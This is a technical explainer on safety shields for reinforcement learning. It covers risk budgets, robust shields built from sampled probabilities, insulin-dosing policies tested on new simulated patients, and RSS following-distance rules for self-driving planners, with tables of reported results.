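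Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose another level has ten shortcuts, each with a 4% risk of capture and a risk-free path beside it. Taking one shortcut and then playing safely carries a 4% risk, so the shield permits every shortcut in turn. An agent that takes all ten gets caught with probability 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the per-action limit, because shields that account for earlier risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They show that the simple version can be useful with a drone that had to deliver a package while the wind sometimes pushed it towards buildings. With limits of 3% and 5%, the agent kept a little further from the buildings than without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of zero.

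### The violation budget

A shield can keep the total within the limit by tracking how much risk the agent has left to spend. This remaining amount is the violation budget. If the choice of route is the only dangerous one in the game and the agent takes the fast route with probability q, the requirement is

0.01(1 − q) + 0.2q ≤ 0.05, so q ≤ 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

The shield therefore permits the fast route at most about 21% of the time. It restricts the agent's probability of choosing each route, and a random draw then picks the route.

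If the maze has a second choice just like the first, the agent has to save some of its budget for that choice. Suppose it takes the cautious route the first time. Its remaining budget b has to satisfy 0.01 + 0.99b = 0.05, which gives b = 4.04%. At the second choice, it can then take the fast route at most 16% of the time.

In general, if the budget is y, the agent's action probabilities π(a) and its budgets v(s′) for the possible next states must satisfy

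Σ_a π(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ y

A violation counts as a risk budget of 1. The agent can divide the remaining budget among states as it likes, as long as each state's share is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

This is a hard limit on the probability of capture but a soft constraint on capture itself, since the ghost may still catch the agent in one game in twenty. It is stronger than the previous section's limit on average harm because it applies at every step, from the start of training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) introduced the first version, which gave a strict guarantee for environments whose safety-related probabilities are known.

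### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

In a game without chance, a shield can enforce a rule and never interfere with an agent that already follows it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always do both when the rule allows some probability of a violation.

Their proof uses a small game that sends the agent to a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the agent is allowed to die in at most half of all games. Using the fatal door only in the left room meets this limit, as does using it only in the right room, but an agent that uses it in both rooms always dies.

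When an agent in the left room chooses the fatal door, the game so far doesn't show what it would have done in the right room. The shield may interfere with a compliant agent if it blocks the move, but if it permits the fatal door in both rooms, some agents will die every time.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have played as safely as possible in situations the game did not reach. It never blocks a compliant agent, but it can let the agent exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and enforces the limit, but it was far too cautious in their tests.

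A better compromise is to decide in advance which risky actions to allow, and in which situations. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe but permitting anything more would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists and approach one step by step. Their software starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice if even the riskiest behavior the shield would then allow stays within the safety limit.

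The software can also add choices while the agent is in use, but only between games, because adding them during a game would break the guarantee. In one game, the shield could open the fatal door on the left, and in another that started from the same rules, the fatal door on the right. Each decision would look safe by itself, but an agent that always used the fatal door would die every time.

The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. One managed a device's power use, with a 5% limit on violations, and the other flew a delivery drone, with a 20% limit.

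| Shield | Power: violations | Power: choices permitted | Drone: violations | Drone: choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All | 24.0% | All |
| No added risk | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on each action | 47.9% | All | 24.0% | All |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between games | 4.7% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The per-action shield permitted every action in both tests, so it had no effect. It did help with a drone that acted at random, keeping violations to 5.2% and permitting more choices than the shield built from a log. But its limit doesn't reliably predict the resulting violation rate, so a designer would have to test each agent separately.

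Violation budgets avoid the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. With a budget of 0.5, the agent can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. Either compliant agent can then play unchanged, and no permitted division of the budget lets an agent use both fatal doors. Heck and colleagues' proof covers shields that receive only the agent's moves, so the two results are compatible.

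### Probabilities learned from samples

These calculations use exact probabilities, which designers rarely have. If the ghost actually catches the agent on the fast route with probability 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.2, the shield still permits that route 21% of the time. The agent then gets caught in about 9% of games, nearly twice the limit.

A designer who knows only that the risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 can build the shield for the worst case:

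0.01(1 − q) + 0.4q ≤ 0.05, so q ≤ 0.04 / 0.39 ≈ 0.10

This shield permits the fast route only about 10% of the time but stays within the budget for every risk in the range. The table compares the two shields for agents that use the fast route as often as they can.

| True risk of the fast route | Captures, shield built for 0.2 | Captures, shield built for 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
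| 0.2 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 13.4% | 7.1% |

The agent collects fewer coins under the second shield. If the true risk were 0.1, an agent could safely take the fast route 44% of the time.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. They try every action many times in every state of a simulator and count where it leads. From the counts, they calculate an interval for each transition probability by a standard statistical method. The shield then applies the budget condition with the worst probabilities in the intervals:

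Σ_a π(a) max_P Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ y

More data narrows the intervals. If the ghost catches the agent in 6 of 30 tries on the fast route, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 39%. With 200 captures in 1,000 tries, it runs from about 18% to 23%. If the risk on the cautious route is known to be 0.01, this narrower interval raises the permitted share of the fast route from about 11% to 18.5%.

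With too little data, it may be impossible to build a shield. If the agent tries the cautious route 30 times and is never caught, the upper end of the interval for the route's risk is still 11.6%. Both routes could then exceed the 5% budget, so a shield could permit neither. Bringing the upper end down to 5% would take at least 72 tries without a capture.

In a real game, the intervals also have to be wider than these, because they all have to be right at once. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, the method allows each interval only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong.

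Counting also can't prove that an outcome is impossible, because one that did not occur in 1,000 tries may still occur later. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

#### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy the shield permits stays within the budget, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one permitted choice. At 95% confidence, up to one shield in twenty could be built from an interval that excludes a true probability, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to those shields.

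The near-optimality theorem limits the reward lost by using the shield. For every policy that is safe across the intervals, the shield permits one that earns nearly as much. The loss relative to the best safe policy in the real game shrinks as the intervals narrow. When the shield uses a simplified version of the game, the theorem also requires that the simplified history determine the full one.

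The software also simplifies the method by spreading spare budget evenly over the possible next states, although the theorem allows the agent to divide it. In the example with two rooms, each room would get 0.5, so an agent could not use the fatal door every time in one room and never in the other. This is still safe, but it can reduce the agent's reward.

#### Tests on three games

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three games, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action.

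- In Media Streaming, the agent loses points whenever its buffer of 20 packets is empty. It can download fast or slowly, and with probability at least one half, it must choose fast no more than 50 times in 100 steps. In the other version, fast downloads tend to raise a danger level that has to stay below a cap.
- Color Bomb Gridworld is a 15-by-15 grid on which the agent slips 10% of the time. The basic rule is to avoid bombs. The stricter version requires an agent that hits a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with probability 0.99.
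- In Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost, with a violation budget of 5%. In the slippery version, where the agent's moves sometimes go wrong, the budget is 50%.

The baseline shields were built from point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With small and moderate samples, these shields often violated the safety threshold, though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold whenever they could be built.

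With few samples, the robust shields were overcautious and their agents earned less reward. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet even a 50% budget. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards came close to those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

The test results are consistent with the theory but could not establish the guarantee on their own. Each evaluation ran 15 episodes, and an agent that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure. The averages over training and three random seeds are less noisy, but the proof is still the main reason to trust the robust shields.

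The amount of data is a bigger concern. Pacman's shield has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples of even one action per state would total more than 92 million. A simulator can supply that many, but a robot or a patient can't, and deliberately trying dangerous actions in the real world would defeat the purpose of the shield.

### Where the model comes from

Shields are practical for these games because most of a game's state doesn't affect safety. The Pacman maze has 28 free squares, so there are up to 2^28, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins. The shield leaves out the coins and tracks only where the agent and the ghost are and which way they face. Könighofer and colleagues say the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

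Someone also has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer made their shields easy to add to standard training software, and they describe modelling as the remaining obstacle. Their software writes the model automatically for its own family of grid games. For any other environment, the user has to write the model in a specialised language, and also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in that function can undo the guarantee, because the shield would then check the wrong state.

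The shield also needs access to the true state. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. Outside a game, those facts would come from sensors or an image classifier, which can be wrong. When part of the state is hidden, finding the best policy is difficult and in some cases provably impossible for any algorithm. Designers can still build cautious shields that block more actions than necessary.

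Continuous movement is another difficulty, because the backward search needs a finite list of states. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop shields for robots with continuous states and actions. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce rules with deadlines, such as returning regularly to a moving charging station. Their method assumes simple motion and known limits on the robot's speed, the station's speed and any disturbance.

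People may also struggle to check the resulting shield. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that software computes shields automatically, so their decisions can be as hard to interpret as the agent's. An engineer can easily work out why the tank's limit is 93 litres, but a table of permitted moves for thousands of states doesn't show why each move is allowed.

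Robust intervals account for having too few samples, but not for a game that changes after sampling. If an update makes the ghost faster and the risk of the fast route rises to 0.6, even the shield built for risks of 0.1 to 0.4 lets the agent get caught 7% of the time. A model that treats the ghost as an opponent trying to catch the agent is more robust to such changes, because it covers any strategy the ghost might adopt. It still fails if the ghost can make moves that the model excludes. Shields for insulin dosing are more vulnerable to this kind of change, because they rely on forecasts learned from data, and a new patient's body may respond differently.

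## Insulin-dosing policies tested on patients they were not trained on

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with diabetes either make too little of it or respond to it too weakly. Many take insulin, and the right dose varies from person to person. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) in one patient and by 60 in another. Starting from 180 mg/dL, two units would bring the first patient to a healthy 100 but the second to a dangerously low 60. A dosing policy trained on the first patient has no direct measurement of this difference.

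In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much less safe insulin-dosing policies are on new patients. They then tested a shield that forecasts the effect of each dose.

### One patient for training, nine for testing

The simulated patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each has one version with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and two with type 2, one using an insulin pump and one not. The simulation's equations build on a family of simulators that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for simulated trials.

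Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, some food, both or neither. The simulator has its own gate, which rejects insulin when the glucose sensor reads below 70 and allows at most eight doses a day. This gate applied to every policy, but it checks only the current glucose reading. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a dose allowed at 120 can still push glucose below 70 later.

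Kwon and colleagues trained the policies with eight algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, which limit expected total cost. Here the cost rises when glucose is too low or too high. Each policy trained on a single simulated patient in one-day episodes, for five million steps, or about 47 years of simulated time. It then ran for seven days, without further training, on the nine other patients in the same group.

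Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index also takes account of how far glucose strays. For a glucose level G, the risk is

risk(G) = 10 × [1.509 × (ln(G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

and the index is the average over time. The risk is just under 8 at both ends of the range. It rises to 22.5 at a glucose level of 50 but only to 11.6 at 200, because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

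### The loss on new patients

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
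| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients. Ten points is nearly two and a half hours a day. On the training patient, all seven met Kwon and colleagues' example safety requirements, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but they failed both on new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did badly even on its training patient, so its small improvement is not useful evidence about generalisation.

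These algorithms limit an expected cost that depends on how the patient's body responds to insulin. A policy trained to stay within the limit for one patient may exceed it for another, because the same dose has a different effect. The chat models discussed earlier could exceed their limit for a different reason, which was that users sent prompts unlike those used in training.

The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. The tests on the training patient also covered seven days, so the longer test doesn't explain the loss. But the comparison includes no policies trained on the other nine patients, so some of the loss may come from patients who are harder for any policy to control. Training on one patient is also an extreme case, because the policy cannot learn that patients differ. Kwon and colleagues chose it to represent a shortage of patient data. A policy trained on dozens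 of virtual patients would probably lose less.

### Forecasting the effect of each dose

The repair leaves the trained policy alone and adds a predictive shield. Its forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose responses. For each patient, the software finds the mix of these responses that best fits recent readings, doses and meals:

w* = the w that minimises ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

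G contains the changes that each typical response predicts, y contains the changes that occurred, and w contains the weights of the mix. The last term keeps the weights small. The calculation needs no retraining and forecasts the next two hours.

At each step, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most and pairs each with every available meal size. It penalises a combination if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat under 180. The new probability of action a is proportional to

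π(a | s) × exp(M(s, a))

where M is 0 for an action without a penalty and −5, −10 or −15 for a penalised one, depending on the algorithm.

These penalties are finite, so the shield is a soft constraint. If the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of −5 on the risky dose lowers its probability to 5.7%. A penalty of −10 lowers it to 0.04%, and a mask would lower it to zero.

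Another weakness of the formula is that it can shift probability to doses the shield has not checked. The shield makes forecasts only for the doses the policy rates most probable, so the rest get no forecast penalty. If the unchecked doses start with a combined probability of 1% and every checked dose gets a penalty of −10, the combined probability of the unchecked doses rises to 99.6%. A separate penalty on larger doses limits the danger while glucose is between 70 and 180.

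Kwon and colleagues also switched off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, leaving the decision to the original policy, because small amounts of noise in this band made the shield overreact and recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60, a fixed rule recommends 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalises all insulin. Switching off the check may well give better control, but the 60 to 80 band includes 70, the limit that the shield is meant to protect, so no forecast guarantee applies when glucose is already close to that limit.

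### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecast exceeds true glucose by at most ε throughout the next two hours, with probability at least 1 − α. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, true glucose stays at or above 70 with at least that probability. For example, if ε = 10, the forecast must be at least 80, so true glucose is at least 70 even if the forecast is 10 too high.

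The proof covers one action at a time, but a day has 288 decisions. It also assumes the action is fixed before anyone sees the forecast. In practice, the shield permits an action because the forecast for that action is high, and some forecasts are high only because they are wrong. The failure rate among permitted actions can therefore exceed α.

The larger problem is the margin of 10. Kwon and colleagues set it at roughly twice the forecaster's typical error, which was 4.4 as a root mean square and 2.8 as a plain average. But in a later test on what they describe as unseen data, the average error ranged from 8.1 for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. This may be because the first test used new days from familiar patients, while the second used new patients. If so, the forecaster also does worse on patients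 it was not trained on. When the average error is 30, a margin of 10 is unlikely to hold with high probability.

### Where the shield helped

The shield usually improved control anyway. It may not need accurate forecasts to distinguish a better dose from a worse one. The table shows the percentage-point change in time in range for new patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
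|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The average over all 24 combinations is 5.6 points, well below the best result of about 14. PCPO gained little because the shield can only reweight the policy's proposed actions, which were poor.

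For type 2 patients without a pump, glucose varied more with the shield than without it under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly but get the patient out of danger. Rescue meals are probably part of the explanation, since low-glucose events became rarer. But high-glucose events became more common, rising from 0.7% to 3.6% with TRPO-Lag.

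Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. Below 70 it requires carbohydrate and blocks insulin. Below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin. Above 250, it requires insulin unless at least two units from earlier doses are still active. These are the results for PPO-Lag on new patients with type 1 diabetes:

| Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
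|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Forecasts | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules can make glucose swing. A forced dose brings high glucose down too far, and the low then triggers a forced snack that sends it back up. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the software can follow them all exactly while the patient gets worse. This is a specification gap, because rules about single moments don't capture the patient's need for steady control over hours.

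Still, for type 1 patients, the fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecasts did with each of the eight algorithms. A doctor worried mainly about a dangerous overnight low might reasonably prefer the fixed rules.

### Shields that adjust while in use

The insulin shield adapts its forecasts to the patient but keeps the same margin however wrong those forecasts are. An earlier shield for simulated robots, described in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025), adjusts both its forecasts and its margin. It uses recent movements to infer the effects of hidden parameters such as friction, mass and gravity, and sets the margin by conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to bound the next one. With 99 past errors and a permitted miss rate of 2%, the basic method uses the 98th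 smallest error as the margin.

Basic conformal prediction assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is false when conditions change. The robot shield therefore uses an adaptive version that keeps updating the margin. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that such methods bound the average miss rate over time. Misses can still cluster just after a change, before the margin has adjusted.

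If no action passes the robot shield's check, it picks the least bad one it has sampled. The theorem bounds the long-run rate of violations by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the miss rate and ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action passes. With δ at 2% and ε̄ at 5%, the bound is 6.9%. In tests with hidden parameters outside the training range, the shield and a safer training method together reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The shield also spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting errors, without any margin. At one step every five minutes, an insulin controller would spend more than eight hours like this.

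A more cautious approach is to start with a tight envelope and widen it as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train whose braking strength is unknown. A train at speed v that slows at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 30 metres per second, the train needs 900 metres if its brakes are guaranteed to slow it at only 0.5 metres per second squared. If measurements later establish a rate of at least 0.85, about 529 metres is enough. Machine-checkable proofs cover both the braking rule and the way the software updates its bounds. The proofs are valid only if the designer has described the measurement noise correctly and the unknown brake parameters stay constant, so brakes that weaken during the journey would invalidate the bound.

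Caution about unfamiliar actions can also make an agent less safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is recomputed as an agent learns the probabilities in its environment. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the default cautious shield and 7.3% with no shield. The shield had kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route because less-explored alternatives looked riskier. To gather data on such alternatives, the method also makes 5% of choices at random without applying the shield, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when choosing insulin doses.

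Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, offer a more suitable model for medicine, which is to hand control to a conservative backup policy before the budget runs out. The learned policy acts only while

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < budget

The estimate assumes the backup takes over after the next action. This avoids the problem with PCPO because the backup doesn't depend on the learned policy's proposals. The method keeps expected cost within budget with high probability if the model's uncertainty estimates are right and the backup is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. An established insulin controller could be the backup, but someone would have to show it is safe for the whole range of patients.

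### From simulated patients to real ones

The diabetes study shows that a policy can meet a safety limit on one simulated patient and violate it on others modeled with the same equations. The drop in safety could be larger in a clinic, because real patients also differ in ways the equations leave out, or smaller, because a real developer would train on more than one patient.

The evidence for the shield transfers less well, because the forecaster was trained and tested on the same simulator. Both the policy and the forecaster also received the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which people often don't know. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added 5.0 points for PPO-Lag, compared with 5.6 under full compliance. For the half-compliance tests, however,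 they reported results for whichever penalty gave the best time in range.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reviews a pilot randomised trial that tested a neural-network insulin controller in patients. The neural network achieved 86.1% time in range, compared with 87.5% for an established controller that plans doses with a model of the body. Patients spent 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the neural network and 1.8% with the established controller. The neural network did not improve glucose control in this trial, but it needed only one-sixth of the computation.

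## A learned driving planner held to distance rules

A car's safe following distance depends on both cars' speeds and brakes and on the follower's reaction time. Basic physics is enough to model this, whereas the insulin shield had to learn its forecasts from data. A self-driving system's planner, which chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, can be a neural network trained on recorded driving. A separate layer can then check each proposed path, called a trajectory, and override it.

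### How companies build the layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, produces trajectories with a generative model and verifies them with a separate onboard layer, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer both a "hard backstop" and "AI-based", and the model that generates the trajectories also supplies some of the signals for checking them. Part of the layer may therefore be a judge, and one error in the shared model could make both the trajectory and the check wrong.

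The chip maker NVIDIA offers Alpamayo, a family of open, end-to-end driving models, in which a single network turns sensor data into a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA's Halos safety software includes rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, which the company describes as deterministic. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the end-to-end model beside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. In the diagram, the car follows the end-to-end plan if the guardrails validate it and a fallback plan if they don't.

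General Motors also puts guardrails on trajectories. Agarwal (2026) argues in *Compound AI* that even with guardrails, engineers can't see why a pure end-to-end model drives as it does, which makes the model hard to validate. GM's network therefore also outputs a map and the positions of other road users, which people can inspect and the guardrails can use.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more heavily on end-to-end networks. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said such networks alone could not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios points out that stricter standards would also favour the company that has done the most testing.

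### The minimum following distance

The best-known set of driving rules for such a layer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence of safety. To show a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat those miles after any change to the planning software.

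RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and the first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

The distance formula assumes the worst from both cars. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The following car takes a response time ρ to react, and until then it is still accelerating at its maximum rate a. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking it can count on. If the cars start at speeds v_f (front) and v_r (rear), the distances are:

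- lead car, until it stops: v_f² / 2B
- following car, during the response time: v_r ρ + ½aρ²
- following car, while braking: (v_r + aρ)² / 2b

The gap has to cover the difference:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². The following car covers 15.38 metres before it brakes and 124.03 metres while braking. The lead car covers 56.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 83.16 metres.

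Under RSS, the situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than d_min. After the response time, the following car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that these rules prevent a collision, since the car starts with a safe gap and, each time the gap becomes too small, the required braking keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again. The layer is a shield because it acts while braking can still prevent the crash.

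Other researchers have checked the argument by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that the rule for following another car prevents collisions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to a design in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one, using the example of a car that has to pull over.

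*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), from a project funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, shows that the formula itself can give too short a distance. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is correct only if the lead car has the better brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and is catching up with a lorry travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s². Both need 56.25 metres to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The car actually needs a gap of 18.75 metres, because it is faster than the lorry for the first 2.5 seconds of braking. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

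### A valid proof with the wrong brakes

If the following car in the first example can brake at only 2 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 83 to about 207 metres. A layer that still assumes 4 m/s² would let the car follow at 83 metres. In the worst case, the car would then hit the stopped lead car at about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. The proof still holds, but it rules out a collision only when the car can brake at b or harder, and this car can't brake at the assumed 4 m/s².

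Engineers can't look up the right braking figure. Overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope or a bend can all reduce braking, and ice can nearly eliminate it. Road conditions may also differ for the two cars. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking on cleared tyre tracks in snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. The following car also can't determine the lead car's maximum braking, which depends on the lead car's tyres and any modifications.

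A distance rule that allows for every worst case at once is impractical, because cars would have to leave the gap needed on ice even when the road is dry. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of 40.5 metres when both have good grip and 727.2 metres when the follower is on ice and the lead car can stop almost instantly.

### The operational design domain

Developers usually respond by limiting where and when the car drives. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, for which a developer has designed and approved a driving system. This envelope restricts the conditions the car drives in, while the following-distance envelope restricts its actions. If the ODD excludes ice, assuming braking of at least 4 m/s² is far more reasonable.

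A safety claim for such a car then covers only the conditions in the envelope. It has the form "within these conditions, the car will not run into the car ahead". Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, concludes that a vehicle has to keep checking whether the conditions it was validated under still hold. It also has to work out how a change affects safety, which is harder than noticing that visibility has dropped.

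Some boundaries are easy to detect, because the car can measure its speed and compare its position with a map. Grip is harder, because a sensor can't measure the friction of road that the tyres haven't reached. Koopman and colleagues suggest inferring it from temperature, weather reports and maps, and testing the brakes from time to time. In near-freezing weather, a car approaching a bridge should treat it as icy even if its sensors have detected no ice.

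They also propose dividing the ODD into many smaller ones, called micro-ODDs, each with its own range of braking values and its own minimum gap. Within each, the RSS proof applies to the worst values in the range, much as the robust shields for games covered every probability in an interval. The car uses short gaps on dry, flat roads and long ones where there may be ice. The proof depends on the car choosing the right micro-ODD, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but it is confined to that choice, where engineers can work on it.

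When conditions fall entirely outside the ODD, the car should switch to a defensive mode, which usually means coming to a stop. The industry calls the end point a minimal risk condition, which a Waymo safety report (2020) describes as a safe stop. After a fault, a Level 2 system, which a person supervises, returns control to the driver. A Level 3 or 4 system, which does the driving itself, must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal risk condition, according to NVIDIA.

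Stopping is a worse fallback for a car than blocking is for an email assistant. A car that drives onto ice leaves its operational design domain (ODD) just when it is least able to stop, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The system therefore has to switch to the fallback before the car leaves its ODD, while the assumptions behind the fallback are still true.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

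The fallback can cause harm if the software misidentifies what has happened. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

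Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact but dangerous when a person is under the car. The software followed its rule on a wrong input, as flight envelope protection did on Qantas flight 72 when it acted on a false angle. A following-distance rule would not have helped, since the pedestrian did not arrive from a lane ahead at a predictable speed. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites the crash as a case where one mishandled interaction stalled an entire deployment.

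### Tests in simulated traffic

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that sits between a trained end-to-end driving network and the car's controls. Its five rules cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either throttle and brake or steering, and if the network's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. In simulated tests of rare situations, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% and raised the success rate by 15%, without lowering the overall driving score.

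The guard takes most of its information from the network it is checking. It considers an obstacle only if it lies near the network's planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every parked vehicle. Radar is a partly independent check because it can detect a solid object that the network's camera detections miss. The red-light rule is weaker because it applies only a partial restriction when the network's reading of the light is uncertain.

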